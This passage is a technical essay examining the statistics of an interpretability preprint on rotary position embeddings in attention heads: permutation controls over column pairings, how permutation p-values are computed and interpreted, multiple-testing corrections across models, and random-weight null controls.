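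Shuffling the queries alone would be a different test. Swapping query columns 2 and 3 while keeping the keys fixed changes M to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5) and raises the antisymmetric fraction from 0 to 0.67. In a real head, D_head would usually change too, and so would the partial correlation that the phase controls are supposed to weaken. This tests whether a statistic of M depends on how a head matches its queries to its keys, but it cannot isolate the rotary pairing, because it destroys the predictor along with the covariates.

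### A scrambled head is a different head

A shuffle leaves M unchanged but changes what a RoPE head computes. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for all but exceptional weights, the only changes to the query and key columns that preserve such a head are the rotations and rescalings within planes that Bento also derived. *MeRoTune* (Faroz, 2026) gives a short proof for a single head. A compensated change to queries and keys preserves the head only if it commutes with RoPE's rotation at every distance. Because the planes have different frequencies, such a change can't mix columns from two planes.

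In general, therefore, the only ordering of the rotary columns that preserves the head is the original one. Even swapping the two columns of one plane changes the head, because the swap is a reflection and reverses the sign of Im(M_t). A shuffle would change only the numerator of Bento's statistic ρ, which compares the effect of the rotations with the size of M. The permutation control would therefore suit ρ better than a fake pairing on GPT-2 does.

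A software error provides a practical check on this algebra. Code quoted in the forum thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk* applies the same reordering to the query and key weights when it converts Llama models between column conventions. The conversion is harmless because the receiving software pairs the columns in the new order. One conversion path in llama.cpp, a program for running language models, left out the corresponding step. According to the description of the fix, llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, this scrambled the attention heads and the model produced gibberish.

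*Leyline* (2026) describes a subtler case. Its code for moving stored keys to new positions assumed the rotate-half pairing, but the model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, pairs neighbouring columns. The code computed the cosine part correctly but got the sine part wrong, so the error vanished for very small moves and grew with distance.

An analysis of weights can contain the same mistake, in which case its "true" pairing is another scramble. Checks at distance zero would not reveal this, because the rotations cancel there. Li's first check for RoPE models, which verified M by matching the scores of tokens with themselves, would therefore succeed under any pairing. Li also checked the planes by rebuilding the full scores from the separate M_t and their frequencies. The rebuilt scores agreed with the model's own to about one part in a million at ordinary precision, and to about 0.01 in the lower-precision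 format used for Llama-3. The baseline in the permutation control is therefore the pairing the model uses.

### What a scrambled pairing still measures

A scrambled imaginary share retains some structure, which can be derived from the definitions of the real and imaginary parts, although the preprint does not do this.

For a plane with columns a and b, define

c_ab = (q_a · q_b)(k_a · k_b)

Expanding the squared norms gives

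‖Re(M_t)‖² = ‖q_a‖²‖k_a‖² + ‖q_b‖²‖k_b‖² + 2c_ab

‖Im(M_t)‖² = ‖q_a‖²‖k_b‖² + ‖q_b‖²‖k_a‖² − 2c_ab

Add c_ab over all planes and call the total c. Let r be the number of rotary columns, M_rot their contribution to M, and S the sum of ‖q_a‖²‖k_a‖² over them. Neither M_rot nor S depends on the pairing. The squared norm of M_rot includes every pair of columns, whether or not they share a plane:

‖M_rot‖² = S + 2 × (sum of c_ab over all pairs of columns)

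A random pairing puts any two given columns into the same plane with probability 1/(r − 1), because column a is equally likely to get each of the other r − 1 columns as its partner. The average of c over random pairings is therefore

average c = (‖M_rot‖² − S) / (2(r − 1))

In the four-column head, ‖M_rot‖² is 0.5 and S is 2.5, so the formula gives −2/6, or −1/3. Direct calculation gives the same average, since c is −1 under the true pairing and 0 under the other two.

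The same argument covers the products of column lengths. Let A be the sum of the squared lengths of the query columns, and B the same sum for the key columns. Combining the terms gives

average total of ‖Im(M_t)‖² = (A × B − ‖M_rot‖²) / (r − 1)

For the example this is (10 − 0.5)/3, or 3.17, which matches the average of 4.5, 2.5 and 2.5.

The scrambled imaginary weight therefore depends on how large the rotary block's contribution to M is relative to the lengths of its columns. This relative size is a block-level confound, because heads can differ in it for reasons unrelated to which columns share a plane.

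This quantity could plausibly be related to previous-token behaviour. If a head uses its rotary columns to match similar content, with key columns that resemble its query columns, then every c_ab is positive or zero, ‖M_rot‖ is large for columns of that length, and the imaginary share tends to be below one half under any pairing. M_rot is also nearly symmetric, which lowers D_head. A previous-token head that has kept a more random arrangement of columns would have a higher share and a higher D_head. A scrambled share could thus correlate with both D_head and previous-token behaviour, which would be enough for attenuation.

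The formula also limits how much of an individual head's imaginary share a scramble can explain. If the query columns all have the same length, and so do the key columns, the imaginary share averaged over random pairings cannot exceed r/(2(r − 1)). With the 16 rotary columns of Pythia-410m, the limit is 0.533. The model's main previous-token head has a share of 0.578, so its arrangement of pairs probably contributes to the share. This assumes that Li's figure uses squared norms and that column lengths vary little.

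Lengths may vary a good deal between planes. Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of queries and keys plane by plane in Gemma 7B and found bands of large values, especially at low frequencies. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for their use of high frequencies. These are measurements of activations, but they indicate that heads spread their weight unevenly over the planes, in a way related to what the heads do.

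When columns have uneven lengths, a shuffle can create a signal as well as destroy one. For example, a head with q₁ = k₁ = e₁, q₃ = k₃ = e₂ and zeros in columns 2 and 4 has all its weight in the plane of columns 1 and 3, and its true imaginary share is 0.5. Both other pairings match each nonzero column with a zero column, so the imaginary parts vanish and the share falls to 0. The scrambled share of such a head reflects how strongly the head concentrates its weight in a few planes, which the true share of 0.5 does not reflect.

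### The result in Pythia

Li found that scrambled phase features still weaken the association of D_head by 31% to 38% on average. The true features weaken it by 60.7% in Pythia-410m and 37.7% in Pythia-1.4B. These match the attenuation figures from the default estimator, so the shuffles presumably used it too. The preprint gives a single range for the scrambled averages without saying which end belongs to which model. Applying the whole range to each model gives the following partial correlations:

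| Model | Before phase controls | With scrambled controls, on average | With true controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | +0.35 | +0.22 to +0.24 | +0.14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.50 | +0.31 to +0.35 | +0.31 |

In Pythia-410m, scrambled features produce between half and two thirds of the true attenuation, a gap of 23 to 30 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4B, they produce at least four fifths, a gap of at most 7 points. Li describes the extra attenuation from the true pairing as marginal in the smaller model (p = 0.039) and not significant in the larger one (p = 0.12).

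From these results and the placebo, Li concludes that the mechanism is "RoPE-specific and largely block-level" and advises readers to treat the finer, pairing-level reading as tentative. That advice is sound, because the shuffles show that arbitrary planes produce much of the same effect. An analyst who had seen only the 61% might have credited all of it to the model's actual planes.

The two positive parts of the conclusion have less support. "RoPE-specific" rests on the difference between 4–22% attenuation in the learned-absolute models and 31–38% under scrambled pairings in Pythia. Both procedures impose arbitrary planes, but they differ in more than the presence of RoPE. The placebo covers all of a head's columns instead of a quarter, and a summary built from column lengths may work better in Pythia because Pythia's rotary columns are less arbitrary than GPT-2's columns. That would be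 an effect of RoPE, but not of the phase's role in previous-token attention.

There is also no comparison with other columns of the same model. Any 16 columns of a Pythia-410m head might yield a share that weakens the association, because that head's M also determines D_head. The non-rotary columns could serve as a placebo to test this.

The preprint does not define "block-level" exactly enough. Li attributes much of the attenuation to membership of the rotary block alone. In Pythia-410m, though, the same 16 column positions belong to the block in every head, so membership is constant across heads and cannot correlate with anything. The shuffles must reflect what each head's block contains, such as the norm of M_rot relative to the column lengths. An analyst could compute that directly and add it to the controls without shuffling.

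This would also give a better estimate of the size of the block-level effect. The effect could be larger than 31–38%, because each random pairing measures the contents of the block with noise, and a noisy control variable removes less of an association than an exact one. Subtracting this figure from the 60.7% isn't safe, because that assumes the smaller reduction is part of the larger one. In the head with two zero columns, the scrambled share measured concentration and the true share did not, so the two covariates may weaken the association by accounting for different variation between heads. A regression with both covariates would show how much the true pairing adds beyond the block-level summary.

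The scrambled result fits Li's reading best in Pythia-1.4B, where little attenuation remains for the pairing to explain. But the preprint reports no rank-based figures for the scrambled pairings, so it is unclear whether the block-level share of the effect depends on the choice of estimator as much as the total does.

### Separating the pairing from the frequency

The 16 rotary columns of a Pythia-410m head can stand in 16! orders, about 21 trillion, but many of these orders are equivalent for the analysis. The imaginary share depends only on which columns share a plane. There are 15 possible partners for the first column, 13 for the next unpaired one, and so on, which gives

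15 × 13 × 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 2,027,025 pairings

The frequency centroid also depends on which frequency each pair receives. Eight pairs can take the eight frequencies in 40,320 ways, so there are 81,729,648,000 pairings with frequency labels. Pythia-1.4B has 32 rotary columns and about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ pairings even without frequency labels.

A random shuffle destroys nearly all of the original structure. Each of the eight true pairs in Pythia-410m survives with probability 1/15, so a random pairing keeps about 0.53 true pairs on average, and about 59% of pairings keep none. A pair that survives usually gets the wrong frequency.

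A full shuffle thus scrambles both pairing and frequency, so it can't show which of them accounts for the increment. In Pythia-410m, the attenuation comes from the imaginary share and not from the frequency centroid. Since the share doesn't use the frequencies, the advantage of the true features in that model more likely comes from the pairing. This evidence is not conclusive, because two covariates together can remove more than either does alone.

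Restricted permutations could separate the effects of pairing and frequency. To test frequency, an analyst would keep every true pair together and shuffle whole planes among the eight frequencies. This would preserve each Re(M_t) and Im(M_t), as well as the imaginary share, and change only the centroid. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that RoPE allows more freedom to mix planes when their frequencies coincide. Swapping two planes with the same frequency would not change the head, so shuffling whole planes tests only the differences in frequency.

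*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found that in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, only the slow planes still matter beyond a few thousand tokens, while the fast ones distinguish neighbouring tokens. Shuffling whole planes requires following the model's storage convention. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that under rotate-half, a contiguous block of column numbers does not correspond to the lowest or the highest frequencies. In Pythia-410m, for example, columns 1 and 9 form one plane and have to move together.

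Testing the pairing alone is harder, because a column cannot change partners unless at least one column also changes frequency. The simplest solution is to re-pair the columns only when computing the imaginary share and keep the centroid at its true value. Another is to exchange partners only between planes of neighbouring frequency. This limits the change in frequency to a factor of about 3 in Pythia-410m and about 1.8 in Pythia-1.4B, whose 16 planes lie closer together. It would also reduce the problem of uneven lengths if neighbouring planes tend to have columns of similar length. An analyst could control length more strictly by exchanging only columns whose lengths nearly match.

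The result also depends on whether all heads receive the same shuffle, which the preprint does not specify. If each head gets its own, the scrambled centroid should have the same expected value in every head, assuming it is a weighted average over the planes, and its variation between heads is then noise. A shared shuffle may preserve more information about the heads than one would expect from a random shuffle, because heads that put their weight into the same columns still resemble one another afterwards. Their scrambled centroids would use the wrong frequencies but remain related to the true ones, and a regression can use such a variable even if the relationship has changed sign.

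### The missing result for Llama-3

Li reports no permutation result for Llama-3-8B, the model with the largest attenuation. RoPE rotates all 128 columns of each head in this model, so M_rot is the whole of M and every column belongs to the rotary block. The explanation for the Pythia models, that the rotary quarter of a head matters as a group, therefore cannot apply to Llama-3 without modification. Column lengths and the norm of M could still produce some attenuation when the pairings are scrambled.

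The control could be more decisive in Llama-3 than in Pythia, because nearly all of the attenuation in Llama-3 comes from the frequency centroid, which depends directly on the labels that a shuffle destroys. If each head received its own shuffle, the centroid should no longer be related to behaviour, and the attenuation should fall from about 98% to a small figure. If the attenuation stayed large, something other than where the weight lies on the frequency scale would be responsible. Shuffling whole planes would be enough for this test and would leave every head's imaginary share unchanged.

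## How is a permutation p-value computed, and what does it mean?

Li summarises the permutation control with one p-value per model, 0.039 for Pythia-410m and 0.12 for Pythia-1.4B. Each reflects how often a scrambled pairing weakens the association of D_head at least as much as the model's own pairing does. In its standard form, the calculation for one model has six steps:

1. Compute the partial correlation between D_head and the previous-token score, controlling for the antisymmetric fraction.
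2. Add the true phase features to the controls, recompute the partial correlation, and record the attenuation as the observed value.
3. Draw a random permutation of the rotary columns and apply it to both queries and keys.
4. Recompute every head's imaginary share and frequency centroid from the permuted columns, then the partial correlation and the attenuation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are n scrambled values.
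6. Count the scrambled values at least as large as the observed one, call this count b, and report

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

Step 1 gives the same result under every permutation, so ranking the attenuation percentages gives the same p-value as ranking the partial correlations that remain. The test is one-sided because only a large attenuation counts as evidence for the true pairing.

### Why the formula adds one

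The fraction of shuffles that match or beat the true pairing, b/n, is a poor p-value because it is zero whenever no shuffle does so, and a p-value of zero would mean that chance could never produce the result. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, describe reporting b/n as a common error in genomics, where most published permutation p-values were too small by about 1/n.

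The added one counts the true pairing among the possible pairings. Fifty shuffles and the true pairing give 51 values. If nothing distinguishes the true pairing from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks. The chance that at most b shuffles match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/51. An analyst who used b/n with a 5% threshold would call a result significant whenever b was 2 or less, for a false-positive rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. With a 1% threshold, the rate would be 1/51, or about 2%.

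The error is worse when there are many tests. Suppose an analyst tested each of Pythia-410m's 384 heads separately with 50 shuffles. Even if the pairing had no effect in any head, b/n would be zero for seven or eight of them, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. Adding one to both b and n makes the smallest possible p-value 1/51. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would then require at least 7,679 shuffles per head for any head to pass at the 5% level.

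Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out a gap in this argument. The shuffled values are rearrangements of the same data, but Phipson and Smyth treat them like independent draws from the null distribution. The formula is valid if the permutations form a group, which means that the set includes the option of changing nothing, the reverse of each permutation, and the result of doing any permutation after another. The set of possible rearrangements is then the same whichever arrangement the analyst starts from.

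Some sets of permutations look reasonable but fail this condition. Hemerik and Goeman give the example of balanced permutations, which move exactly half of the treated cases into the control group. Researchers have used them in published work, although they produce too many false positives.

The set of all permutations of the rotary columns is a group, and so is the set that shuffles whole planes among the frequencies. Discarding every shuffle that keeps a true pair leaves a set that is not a group. Exchanges between planes of neighbouring frequency don't form a group either, because two exchanges in a row can move a column two planes away. One simple fix is to divide the planes into fixed blocks beforehand, such as the first and second, then the third and fourth, and shuffle columns only within each block. Shuffles among columns of similar length also need length classes that are fixed beforehand.

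A random draw can repeat an earlier permutation or reproduce the original, which makes the exact p-value slightly smaller than the formula gives. Phipson and Smyth give the example of comparing two groups of five, which has 252 arrangements. With 100 draws and b = 0, the exact p-value is 0.0080 and the formula gives 0.0099. Pythia-410m has about 82 billion pairings with frequency labels, so the difference is negligible.

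### Reconstructing the counts

Li reports neither b nor the formula, but both can be inferred from the published figures. With 50 permutations, b/n must be a multiple of 0.02, so it cannot equal the 0.039 reported for Pythia-410m. However, 2/51 is 0.0392. Li therefore most likely used the formula with the added one, and exactly one shuffle matched or beat the true pairing in that model. If Li also used 50 permutations for Pythia-1.4B, the closest match to the reported 0.12 is 6/51, or 0.118, which means that five shuffles matched or beat the true pairing.

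In the 31–38% range of scrambled averages, the 31% probably belongs to Pythia-1.4B and the 38% to Pythia-410m. About 45 of the 50 scrambled values in Pythia-1.4B were below the true attenuation of 37.7%, so their average could reach 38% only if a few values were extremely high. If this assignment is right, the true pairing adds about 23 percentage points of attenuation in Pythia-410m and 7 in Pythia-1.4B.

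Such small counts leave a wide margin of error. The table shows the p-value for several counts out of 50, with a 95% interval for the tail share, which is the fraction of all possible permutations that would do at least as well as the true pairing.

| Shuffles that match or beat the true pairing | p-value | 95% interval for the tail share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 (Pythia-410m) | 0.039 | 0.05% to 10.6% |
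| 2 | 0.059 | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 5 (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.118 | 3.3% to 21.8% |

One more successful shuffle in Pythia-410m would have raised its p-value above 0.05. Even with no successful shuffles, the interval for the tail share would have included 5%, so 50 shuffles were too few to show that the share is below 5%.

0.039 is still a valid p-value. Phipson and Smyth object to treating permutation p-values as estimates, and stress that the formula controls false positives however few permutations the analyst draws. But a small n reduces power, and another 50 shuffles of the same weights could easily put the p-value on the other side of 0.05. If the tail share in Pythia-410m is exactly 3.9%, a repeat would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 41% of the time. That chance would be 74% if the tail share were 2%, and about 8% if it were 8%.

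### How many shuffles would be enough?

The number of shuffles needed to place the tail share on one side of 0.05 depends on its distance d from 0.05. For a 95% interval, a rough formula is

n ≈ 0.18 / d²

About 200 shuffles are enough to distinguish a tail share of 2% from 5%. A share of 3.9% needs about 1,600, and a share of 4.5% needs more than 7,000. With 10,000 shuffles, the margin of error near 5% is about 0.4 percentage points.

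Running this many shuffles is practical because most of the calculation never changes. M stays fixed, so the analyst computes its eigenvalues once. The previous-token scores come from the intact model, so they stay fixed too. The real and imaginary norms of any plane depend only on the lengths and dot products of its columns. Pythia-410m has 384 heads, and the dot products among each head's query columns and among its key columns total about 200,000 numbers. Each new shuffle only requires looking up some of these numbers, adding them, and fitting two regressions across the heads. An ordinary computer should handle 10,000 shuffles easily, and none of them requires running the language model.

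If every head receives the same permutation and the analyst tests only the imaginary share, a program could evaluate all of Pythia-410m's roughly two million pairings instead of sampling them, which would leave no sampling error. An analyst who samples should fix the number of shuffles in advance. Drawing more after a borderline result does no harm if the total is large and predetermined, but stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 favours a positive result.

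### What the null hypothesis says about the columns

More shuffles would only improve the estimate of how unusual the true column labelling is among relabellings of one fixed set of weights. In Pythia-410m, the true labelling produces more attenuation than about 98% of the relabellings that Li drew. This result describes the trained matrices and doesn't depend on any assumption about how they arose.

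Treating the rank as a p-value needs a justification, and Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, distinguish two. Randomisation tests rely on an experimenter having assigned the labels at random, while permutation tests rely on random sampling and assume that the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning equally likely in any order.

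Li's shuffle satisfies neither condition. RoPE assigns frequencies to columns by their index, in the same way in every head, and training then shapes each column to suit its frequency. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also examines whether a set of weights has exchangeable parts, but does so to test whether two models were trained independently. Its exact p-values require that the weights start in a random state that favours no unit and that training treats all units alike. Setting each unit's learning rate according to its index would violate the second requirement.

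RoPE violates exchangeability in a similar way, because a column's index determines its frequency and therefore its gradients. In a model with learned absolute position embeddings, such as OPT-1.3B, the columns of a head are exchangeable under the usual training methods. The permutation test's guarantee would therefore hold in OPT-1.3B, where there is no true pairing to detect, but not in Pythia, which uses RoPE.

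Differences in column length can make this misleading. As in the earlier example of a head with two zero columns, a shuffle that pairs long columns with short ones makes the scrambled share reflect how uneven the lengths are, even though the true share may not. If unevenness is related to previous-token behaviour, the scrambled features will attenuate the association more than they otherwise would, and the p-value will be too large. If unevenness only adds noise, the scrambled features will do worse than the true ones for a reason unrelated to the phase, and the p-value will be too small.

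The null hypothesis that the columns are exchangeable is therefore already doubtful, for reasons that may have nothing to do with previous-token heads. A small p-value suggests that the frequency labels matter for this statistic, but it doesn't show that they matter because of the phase. Shuffling columns only within fixed length classes would remove much of this problem.

According to *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (2019), permutation tests often approach their intended false-positive rate as the sample grows, even without exchangeability. This offers little assurance for a head with only 16 rotary columns. Statisticians also have to prove the property for each kind of statistic, and nobody appears to have done so for the attenuation of a partial correlation.

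### One permutation for all heads, or one for each

Whether all heads receive the same permutation affects both what the p-value means and how much information the scrambled features retain. The code Li released with the preprint should show which scheme Li used.

The real labelling assigns columns to planes in the same way in every head. Applying each permutation to all heads preserves this consistency, so the test compares the real assignment with others that the whole model could have used.

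Using a separate permutation for each head destroys the consistency of the columns' roles across heads as well as the pairing. The scrambled features then retain less information, and the differences between shuffles tend to average out over the 384 heads. Both effects make the true pairing stand out more and lower the p-value. A significant result would then show that the columns have consistent roles across heads or that the true pairing matters, but not which.

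The permutations in each scheme form a group, so the formula is appropriate for either, but the two schemes test different null hypotheses. Reporting both versions would take little extra work and would be informative.

### Genes, subjects and heads

Neither version supports conclusions about models that Li did not test. Geneticists had a similar argument about what a p-value generalises to. A microarray experiment measures the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen people, and researchers often ask whether a set of related genes responds to a disease more than other genes do. Some methods compute the p-value by permuting the genes, and others by permuting the people.

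Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, argued strongly for permuting people rather than genes. A p-value describes what would happen if the experiment were repeated, so its meaning depends on what would change in the repetition. Permuting people corresponds to repeating the experiment with new people and the same genes, which is how biologists replicate experiments. Permuting genes corresponds to measuring new genes in the same people, which gives no assurance that the result would hold for anyone else.

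One group claimed that its gene-based method could produce statistically meaningful results without experimental replication. Goeman and Bühlmann replied that this was true only for the particular pair of subjects on the array.

Permuting genes also treats them as independent, which they rarely are. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 20 people in two groups with no real differences between them, using 10,000 genes divided into sets of 100. With uncorrelated genes, a nominal 5% test rejected 3.2% of the time. When the genes within a set had a correlation of 0.5, it rejected 12% of the time. The inflation was proportionally greater at stricter thresholds, with a nominal 0.1% test rejecting 4.9% of the time. Phipson and Smyth likewise recommend permuting samples rather than genes when there is a choice.

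Attention heads resemble the genes in this debate, and trained models resemble the people. Heads in a model share layers, training data and a random starting point, and they adapt to one another during training. Li's column permutation works at a still lower level, relabeling the columns within each head. Repeating it would assign new labels to the same columns of the same heads in the same model. The p-value of 0.039 therefore doesn't show that the result would hold in a new training run of Pythia-410m, much less in Mistral or Qwen. Training Pythia-410m several times from different random seeds and repeating the analysis on each run would test whether the result holds across training runs.

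The comparison with genetics is limited. Genetic studies are seldom about a single patient, but a single language model may have millions of users, so an analyst may reasonably want to know whether the pairing matters in that model. Li's titles and conclusions, however, are about RoPE in general, and testing that claim requires using models as the units of analysis.

### The test across seven models

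Li makes this choice in a separate comparison of positional schemes, which does not involve the phase features. For each model, Li takes the five heads with the highest previous-token scores, ranks them by D_head among all the model's heads, and reports their median percentile.

| Model | Positional scheme | Median D_head percentile of the top five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.14 |
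| GPT-2 | Learned absolute | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.23 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE | 0.79 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE | 0.85 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE | 0.89 |

Every RoPE model has a higher value than every other model. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven models carry the label "RoPE", and only one puts the three highest values in that group, so the p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. The 35 arrangements cover every possibility, including the real labeling, so the p-value has no sampling error and does not need one added to its numerator and denominator.

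This p-value is one-sided. A two-sided test gives 2/35, or 0.057, because it also counts the arrangement in which the RoPE models all rank lowest, which an analyst could have reported as an equally perfect separation. The one-sided test is appropriate only if Li predicted the direction before seeing the data, and Li's list of preregistered questions and predictions does not include this comparison. The argument that RoPE should leave a rotational imprint is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if it had been registered as a prediction.

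Li also reports a head-level p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the same contrast, more than a thousand times smaller. This calculation treats the top heads as independent observations, so five heads from one model count as much as one head from each of five models. Li labels the figure descriptive and calls the model "the honest experimental unit", a choice that Goeman and Bühlmann's argument supports.

The separation remains perfect when Li takes the top one, three or ten heads instead of five, and when Li leaves out any single model. These checks show that the pattern does not depend on one cutoff or one model, but they add no independent evidence because they use the same seven models.

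More models would help considerably, as the smallest attainable p-values show:

| RoPE models and others | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Adding one more RoPE model with the same pattern would bring even the two-sided p-value below 0.05. Li names Qwen and Mistral as candidates. With nine models, the one-sided result would remain significant even if the lowest RoPE model fell just below the highest of the others, because the p-value would be 2/126, or 0.016. With seven models, the same overlap would give 2/35, or 0.057, which is not significant.

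The row for four and four matches an experiment Ronald Fisher described, which tested a lady's claim that she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. He presented eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 possible orders, so the chance of identifying all four milk-first cups by guessing was 1/70. Hemerik and Goeman explain in their paper on the experiment that this probability holds whatever the lady's habits, because the experimenter chose the order at random.

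Positional schemes were not randomly assigned to the seven models, which also differ in training data, size and normalisation method. Two of the three RoPE models also belong to the same family, Pythia. Counting those two as one leaves two RoPE families against four other models, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is then 1/15, or 0.067. The perfect separation is still striking, but it is less surprising than a p-value of 0.029 would suggest.

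### Two models and two estimators

Another problem with the pairing test is that Li ran it on two models. If the true pairing were unremarkable in both, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be almost 10%. The Bonferroni correction doubles the smaller p-value to 0.078, and the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Li uses elsewhere, gives the same figure. With 50 shuffles, only a count of zero would give a Bonferroni-corrected p-value below 0.05, at 2/51.

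This kind of correction is right for the claim that the pairing matters in Pythia-410m specifically. For the broader claim that it matters in at least one of the two models, an analyst can combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which uses their product and gives about 0.03. The two results point in the same direction, so the combined evidence is somewhat stronger than 0.078 suggests. This calculation assumes that each p-value is valid, and it would have been more convincing if Li had chosen it in advance.

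Running many tests without correcting for their number can produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a version of the language model BERT that has random weights. Researchers passed 300 film-review sentences through the model and correlated many components of its activations with the sentences' sentiment. Several of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the model had not been trained. Standard corrections for multiple testing easily remove such findings, provided that analysts report how many tests they ran.

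The choice of estimator adds to that number. Li reports no p-values for the fully rank-based estimator, under which the true features attenuate the association less. The attenuation from scrambled features would probably change too, so the ranks could rise or fall. Correcting for two models and two estimators would raise the smallest p-value to 0.16. That correction is too severe because the estimators use the same data and their results are related. It would be simpler to name one estimator as the primary analysis before running any shuffles and to report the other beside it.

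### Why p = 0.12 does not make the pairing irrelevant

In Pythia-1.4B, the true pairing did better than about 45 of 50 shuffles, which is mild evidence that the pairing matters. The nonsignificant result doesn't show that the pairing makes no difference, because a test with so few shuffles and one set of weights had limited power to produce stronger evidence.

A rough calculation can estimate that power. If the scrambled attenuations in Pythia-1.4B average 31% and follow a bell curve, the count of five implies a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The true pairing would then have to add nearly 9 points to reach the 5% threshold, even with unlimited shuffles, so a real contribution of 5 points would go undetected.

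The results also do not establish a difference between the two models. One successful shuffle in 50 and five in 50 are compatible with the same underlying rate, and Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.20. It would therefore be premature to explain why the pairing matters in the smaller Pythia model and not in the larger one.

The pairing also plainly matters to what a RoPE head computes, as the llama.cpp conversion error showed. The permutation test covers a much narrower question, whether two summaries of the phase account for more of D_head's association when they use the real planes. The answer could be no because the summaries are crude, or because the contents of the rotary block already account for the same variation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between what researchers measure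 and what they make claims about among the main ways interpretability results go wrong.

To show that the pairing adds little, an analyst would have to decide beforehand how small a contribution counts as negligible and show that a confidence interval for the contribution stays below that limit. Li already computes intervals for the partial correlations by resampling whole layers, and the same method could produce one for the difference between true and scrambled attenuation. In Pythia-1.4B, the 7 points that the true pairing seems to add correspond to a change of about 0.03 in the partial correlation. The interval for that correlation is 0.21 wide, although the difference should be less uncertain if it is computed on the same heads.

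## Which other null controls are used, and what does each rule out?

A column permutation never changes M, so it cannot show whether a D_head of 0.61 is high, whether training produced it, or whether a randomly chosen head would score as high. Those questions require randomising something else, and researchers have randomised the directions of a matrix, the weights of a whole network, the choice of heads and the labels in the data. The explanations each control can rule out depend on what it keeps fixed.

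### Randomising the directions of M

Li compares heads with a random-orientation null, which keeps the singular values of M and randomises its directions. Any matrix has a decomposition

M = UΣVᵀ

Each column of U is a direction on the query side, paired with a direction on the key side in the same column of V. The corresponding singular value in Σ measures how strongly M acts along that pair. For each draw, Li keeps Σ and replaces U and V with random sets of perpendicular directions. The resulting matrix has the same rank and norm as the trained one, but no learned relationship between its query and key directions.

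The baseline for the antisymmetric fraction follows from the definition. The square of the fraction equals

½ × (1 − tr(M²) / ‖M‖²)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With random directions, tr(M²) averages only ‖M‖²/d, where d is the length of the token vector. GPT-2 has d = 768, so the subtracted term is about 0.001. Half of the squared weight is then antisymmetric and the fraction is √½, or 0.707, whatever the singular values are.

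For D_head, the baseline for a very large random matrix is 2/π, or about 0.64, because the eigenvalues spread evenly over all angles φ in the complex plane and the average of |sin φ| is 2/π. A 64-dimensional head has a few real eigenvalues, which lower the ratio, and Li's random draws for GPT-2 gave 0.608.

On the antisymmetric fraction, 140 of GPT-2's 144 heads differ from the null by more than two standard deviations. This count shows that training changed the orientation of nearly every head, but it doesn't show that the changes were large. The same algebra implies that the fraction varies between random draws with a standard deviation of only about 1/(2d), or 0.0007. A head with a fraction of 0.70 would therefore lie ten standard deviations below the null without being meaningfully less directional than a random matrix. The size of the departure is more informative. A cluster of GPT-2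 heads, mostly in the first layer, lies far below the baseline on both statistics, and Li reads these as heads that match content.

The null is most useful for interpreting the RoPE models, where, unexpectedly, the previous-token heads are the ones that resemble random matrices on D_head. In Pythia-410m, the previous-token heads have D_head values from 0.1 standard deviations below the null to 5.0 above it, while the median head is 11 below. In Pythia-1.4B, the median is 3.7 standard deviations below the null for previous-token heads and 13.9 below for all heads.

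In Pythia-410m's training checkpoints, previous-token behaviour forms within the first few billion tokens. Over roughly a hundred times as much further training, the median D_head falls from its random value to 0.395, while the previous-token heads stand out because they stay near their random starting value.

One plausible reason is that matching similar content requires an M that gives high scores to similar vectors, and such a matrix is close to symmetric. In GPT-2, the antisymmetric fraction correlates at −0.59 with attention to earlier copies of the same token and at −0.50 with induction behaviour. A RoPE head can single out the previous token through Im(M_t), which M does not contain, so there is less reason for its M to become symmetric. The word "retained" fits Pythia-410m better than Pythia-1.4B, though, because the larger model's previous-token heads have lost some of their initial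 D_head.

A head that had learned nothing would also have a D_head of about 0.61, so a high value does not distinguish it from a working previous-token head. This weakens D_head as a tool for finding positional heads without running the model. The imaginary share is better because training moves it away from its random value in previous-token heads, though only slightly.

### Randomising the network

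The random-orientation null applies to one matrix at a time. A more general approach is to run the entire analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025, takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of the brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of places they tested.

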